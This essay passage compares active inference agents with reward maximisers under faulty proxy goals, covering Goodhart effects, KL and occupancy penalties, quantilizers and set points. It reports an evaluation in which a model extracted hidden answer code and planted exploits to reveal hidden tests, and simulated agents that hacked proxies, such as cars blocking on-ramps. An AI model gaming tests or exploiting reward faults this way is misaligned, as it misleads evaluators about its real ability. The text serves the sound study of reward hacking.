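Their explanation of the effect is geometric. For example, suppose the cleaning robot divides an hour between scrubbing, for a share x, and polishing, for a share y. The true reward is 2x + y. The proxy, which depends on how shiny the pictures look, is x + 2y. A robot that starts idle and raises the proxy as fast as it can adds two minutes of polishing for every minute of scrubbing until the hour is full. By then the true reward has risen from 0 to 1.33. The robot can raise the proxy further only by replacing scrubbing with polishing. Replacing all of it raises the proxy from 1.67 to 2 but lowers the true reward to 1.

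Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward starts to fall. The designer needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, treated as vectors (37 degrees in the example). Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below a threshold that depends on this limit. In the example, it stops as soon as the hour is full, with a reward of 1.33 when 2 was available. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of that reward on average, depending on the environment.

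Recent work supports the second premise in larger systems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that most experienced developers now expect most reward functions to have loopholes, and that the problem can occur in "any objective-maximizing system". *Breaking Bad* (2026) cites evidence that a model that learns to hack its reward can become misaligned in other ways.

A case from June 2026 shows how far a score can diverge from the task it is meant to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put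 exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports the resulting estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours |

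METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and notes that evaluation prompts can affect how much a model cheats. The case does not involve active inference, but a passed test is an observation, and an agent whose preferences assigned passed tests a probability of 0.99 would have the same reason to look for the hidden answers.

### A set point limits ambition

A thermostat has no use for a hotter room once it reaches its target. Active inference might limit an agent in a similar way, because a preference distribution specifies how probable an outcome should be. Suppose C gives 0.99 to a clean room and 0.01 to a dirty one, and the robot can see the room directly. Its scores in nats depend on how reliably it keeps the room clean:

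| Chance of a clean room | Expected log preference (higher is better) | Divergence from C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.470 | 0.144 |
| 0.99 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | −0.011 | 0.009 |
| 1 | −0.010 | 0.010 |

An agent that maximises expected log preference gains 0.045 nats by raising the probability of its preferred observation from 0.99 to 0.9999, so it has a reason to buy a spare mop and keep visitors out. An agent that minimises the divergence has no such reason, and would score slightly worse on its own objective if it did so. This difference bears on the familiar worry that maximisers take ever more extreme precautions for ever smaller gains.

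But the limit applies only to how reliably the agent gets what it prefers, and the agent may prefer the wrong thing. A matching robot that prefers clean-looking pictures with probability 0.99 stops once it has a 99 per cent chance of the wrong outcome. If ordinary cleaning produces such pictures with a probability of only 0.9, the robot still gains 0.144 nats by raising that to 0.99, and may take drastic steps to do so.

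The limit also depends on the precision β. Doubling it squares both preferences and then rescales them, which moves the set point from 0.99 to 0.9999, the level that the agent previously had no reason to reach. As β goes to infinity, the set point goes to 1. The limit also disappears if the agent's model treats the remaining uncertainty as noise in the observation, as with the 70/30 machine.

A reward maximiser can also have limits. Any precaution with a penalty above 0.045 nats would make it stop at 0.99 too. A designer can also give it a target quantity, such as a reward of −(T − 37)² for temperature T, which makes 40 degrees as bad as 34. A bell-shaped preference distribution C gives the active inference agent the same target. Increasing β does not remove this kind of set point, but the set point comes from the shape of the reward, not from the entropy term.

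Another way to limit optimisation is to use a satisficer, which picks at random among the actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse this case by writing the proxy as true value plus an error. They assume that the error is heavy-tailed, so extreme errors are not very rare, and independent of the true value, which has a sufficiently lighter tail. They prove that as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted actions eventually falls back to that of actions picked without any selection, because almost every action that clears a very high threshold does so through error. A satisficer is therefore safe only if its threshold is modest, and the designer has to know how high it can be set.

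### A penalty for leaving preferred outcomes

The entropy term might also restrain the agent by keeping it from staking everything on one faulty outcome. What it does is clearer if we rewrite it. In a fully observed world with finitely many outcomes, the negative entropy of the forecast equals its divergence from the uniform distribution U, minus a constant. So

G(a) = −βE[R(s)] + KL[Q(s | a) ‖ U(s)] + constant

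The entropy term penalises moving away from a uniform distribution over outcomes. This is a strange baseline, since most possible arrangements of a room, for example, are messy.

Methods for preventing reward hacking usually keep the agent close to a trusted policy instead, such as the behaviour of people who already do the job. Suppose a robot's day can end in 100 ways. Ninety-nine are ordinary and have a proxy reward of 5. The other exploits a fault in the proxy and has a reward of 10, but under the trusted policy it happens once in a million days. If C is proportional to a reference distribution times exp(βR), the preferred probability of the exploit is:

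| Precision β | Uniform reference | Trusted reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00015 |
| 3 | 0.99997 | 0.77 |
| Limit of infinite β | 1 | 1 |

The protection in the right-hand column comes from the trusted policy, which contains information that the reward lacks. An active inference designer can build this information into C, as in KL-penalised training. In the last row, neither reference makes a difference. The theorems in which active inference selects reward-maximising actions take β to infinity, and this limit removes both the entropy term's restraint and the set point on probability.

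The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, puts a firmer limit on the agent. It ranks the actions that the trusted policy might take by their proxy reward, then samples from the top fraction in proportion to their probability under that policy. If the fraction is 1 per cent, no action becomes more than 100 times as probable as it was under the trusted policy, so the exploit happens at most once in 10,000 days, however large its proxy reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) and Skalse and colleagues both list quantilizers among the alternatives to plain maximisation.

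A KL penalty has no such cap. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the trusted policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the trusted one. Suppose a language model's outputs exceed a proxy reward of t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The trainer can shift a little probability to the extreme outputs:

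| Outputs made more likely | Trusted probability | New probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| Above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

The second policy gains as much as the first at a five-hundredth of the KL divergence. If the extreme rewards are errors, its outputs are in fact hardly any better than before, because it almost always does what the trusted policy would do. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". (The last column, the chi-squared divergence, averages how many times more probable the new policy makes its own outputs, minus one. It grows as the outputs become more extreme.)

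Stating goals as a distribution gives some protection against Goodhart effects. The log preference of a discrete outcome is never above 0, so it cannot have an unlimited upper tail. A reward that is heavy-tailed under a reference distribution has no preference distribution relative to that reference, because Z is infinite at every positive β. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward gives a reward maximiser the same protection. They also warn that bounding a goal that is truly heavy-tailed creates a new error. For example, a share-trading agent whose rewards are capped has no incentive to consider very large gains or losses. Even a valid C can place one faulty outcome hundreds of nats above all the ordinary ones.

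It is unclear how much this matters for today's language models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies in training, and found their rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1 per cent of the time would add only about 0.026 to the average reward, at a divergence of 13.35 nats. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. However, Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why current training works.

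Laidlaw and colleagues start from a weaker assumption about the proxy, that it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of a trusted policy. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the trusted policy gets. For any new policy that does only things the trusted policy sometimes does, they prove

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

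Gains are relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies, or how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the designer can no longer rule out a loss.

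In one of their tests, a program gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The true reward reflects the patients' health, and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin. The table shows the median true reward in thousands, along with results from a traffic simulator where the true reward is minus the total commuting time:

| Training | Glucose | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 |
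| Trusted policy | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 |

In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed. The unrestrained program raised it by having self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them never moved. The results for the penalties use the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer could not measure in practice, so they somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work. However, Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

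In the glucose test, penalising the program for acting differently from the trusted policy worked no better than using the trusted policy itself. Slightly smaller doses at every step can together cause dangerous glucose levels, so a policy can have very different results from the trusted one even when its actions are similar. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising differences in results works better. Expected free energy also measures divergence in results, but from the preferred observations, C, rather than from the trusted policy's results. If C comes from the faulty proxy, the penalty therefore encourages the agent to seek results that the proxy wrongly favours.

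### Curiosity about the goal

An agent that values information might discover that its goal is wrong, but whether it can act on the discovery depends on what its model treats as uncertain. Suppose the robot has a fixed preference, C, for books to be on the shelf, while the owner's wishes are a hidden state in its model. The robot may ask about those wishes to reduce its uncertainty, learn that the owner wanted the books left on the table, and shelve them anyway, because the answer corrects its belief about the owner without changing C.

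The owner's answer matters only if C depends on what the owner wants. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for putting the books in the right place and −1 for putting them in the wrong place, asking carries a penalty of 0.1, and the owner gives no other feedback. If the robot thinks each of the two places is equally likely to be right, acting at once has an expected reward of 0 and asking first has an expected reward of 0.9. A reward maximiser therefore asks because it is uncertain about the goal, even without a bonus for information. Both frameworks can represent this uncertainty.

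The epistemic term can still make the robot more cautious than its expected reward would justify. If the robot is 97 per cent sure where the books belong, acting at once is worth 0.94 and asking is worth 0.90, so a reward maximiser acts without asking. With β = 1, an active inference robot adds 0.13 to the value of asking for the information it expects from the answer. This brings asking to 1.03, so the robot asks first. A designer who doubts the robot's confidence might welcome the extra caution, but raising β removes this effect too. Neither robot can learn that the owner meant to give the books away if its model contains only the shelf and the table.

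Researchers who study reward functions have developed training methods that account for uncertainty about the goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes weakening the agent's learning wherever the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy itself, and proves that an optimal policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy under the true reward. Both methods need some indication of where the proxy is wrong, which curiosity about the rest of the world doesn't provide.

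*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa et al., 2024) makes a safety case from within active inference research. It argues that an agent's world model supplies its preferences, because in active inference "expectations are preferences". An AI system that learns a person's world model would therefore learn how to be aligned with that person. The paper presents itself as a map of research questions, so the argument is most fairly judged as a proposal.

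The proposal would give a system better information about its goal than a single handwritten proxy. But people expect many things they do not want. If the owner expects the telephone to interrupt dinner, a robot that read this expectation as a preference would arrange a call. The robot has to separate the owner's forecasts from the owner's preferences, and behaviour alone does not determine how to divide them. It also needs a reason to act on the preferences it learns, since a swindler can model his victim's preferences very well without serving them. The designer has to make the robot's own preference distribution, C, depend on the owner's, and an error in that step would misspecify the robot's goal just as an error in a handwritten proxy would.

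### Several needs at once

To survive, an animal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and water all within limits. Giving an artificial agent several set points might likewise keep any single goal from dominating its behaviour. In active inference, a designer multiplies the preference distributions for the separate needs, which adds their log preferences.

Suppose the robot's floor and battery are both two units below target, and each hour of work raises one of them by one unit. If each need has a bell-shaped preference with a standard deviation of one unit, its log preference is minus half the squared distance from the target, plus a constant. If the robot has two hours, spending both on the floor gives a total loss of 2, while spending an hour on each gives a loss of 1, so it divides its time. If it instead got a fixed reward per unit, slightly higher for the floor, it would spend both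 hours on the floor.

This balance is a sensible safeguard, and raising β does not remove it, because β multiplies every loss by the same factor. But the balance comes from the squared terms in the losses, so a reward maximiser with the same losses divides its time in the same way.

Balancing needs can also spread an error in one need to the others. Suppose the designer sets the battery target too high, so the battery appears to be six units short. Because the largest shortfall counts most, the robot spends both hours charging and leaves the floor dirty. If the target is impossible to reach, the floor may stay dirty permanently. Balancing also doesn't protect anything that no need represents, so a robot can keep its floor clean and its battery charged while draining dirty water into the neighbour's garden.

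Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö designed tests for this kind of goal in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024). Their benchmarks cover needs with a target level, goals with diminishing returns, and resources that several agents share. An agent can fail by maximising a need that has a target, or by pursuing one objective at the expense of the rest. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and colleagues tested language models on simplified versions. Some models behaved well at first but later began maximising a single objective without limit, although the task called for balance. These results suggest that giving an agent several set points is not enough to make it respect them, though the tests do not compare active inference with reward maximisation.

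### Testing the two agents on the same wrong goal

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives an active inference agent and a reward maximiser the same wrong goal and compares how far each departs from the intended one. Torresan and colleagues varied how sharp their agents' preferences were, but all the agents had the right goal. The nearest result is from Sajid and colleagues' FrozenLake trial with a penalty for the hole and no reward for the frisbee. Both kinds of agent scored zero, but there was nothing in the game to exploit, and the trial did not vary how strongly the agents optimised.

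A direct test could use the scrubbing and polishing robot, with some uncertainty about what each activity does. Researchers would convert the proxy into C by the log-reward map, raise β in steps, and record the true reward earned by an active inference agent and a plain reward maximiser. They would also need a reward maximiser with the same entropy and information bonuses as the active inference agent, to separate the effect of the bonuses from the effect of calling the goal a preference. If the renaming argument is right, this third agent will match the active inference agent at every β, and the plain reward maximiser will come to match them both as β grows.
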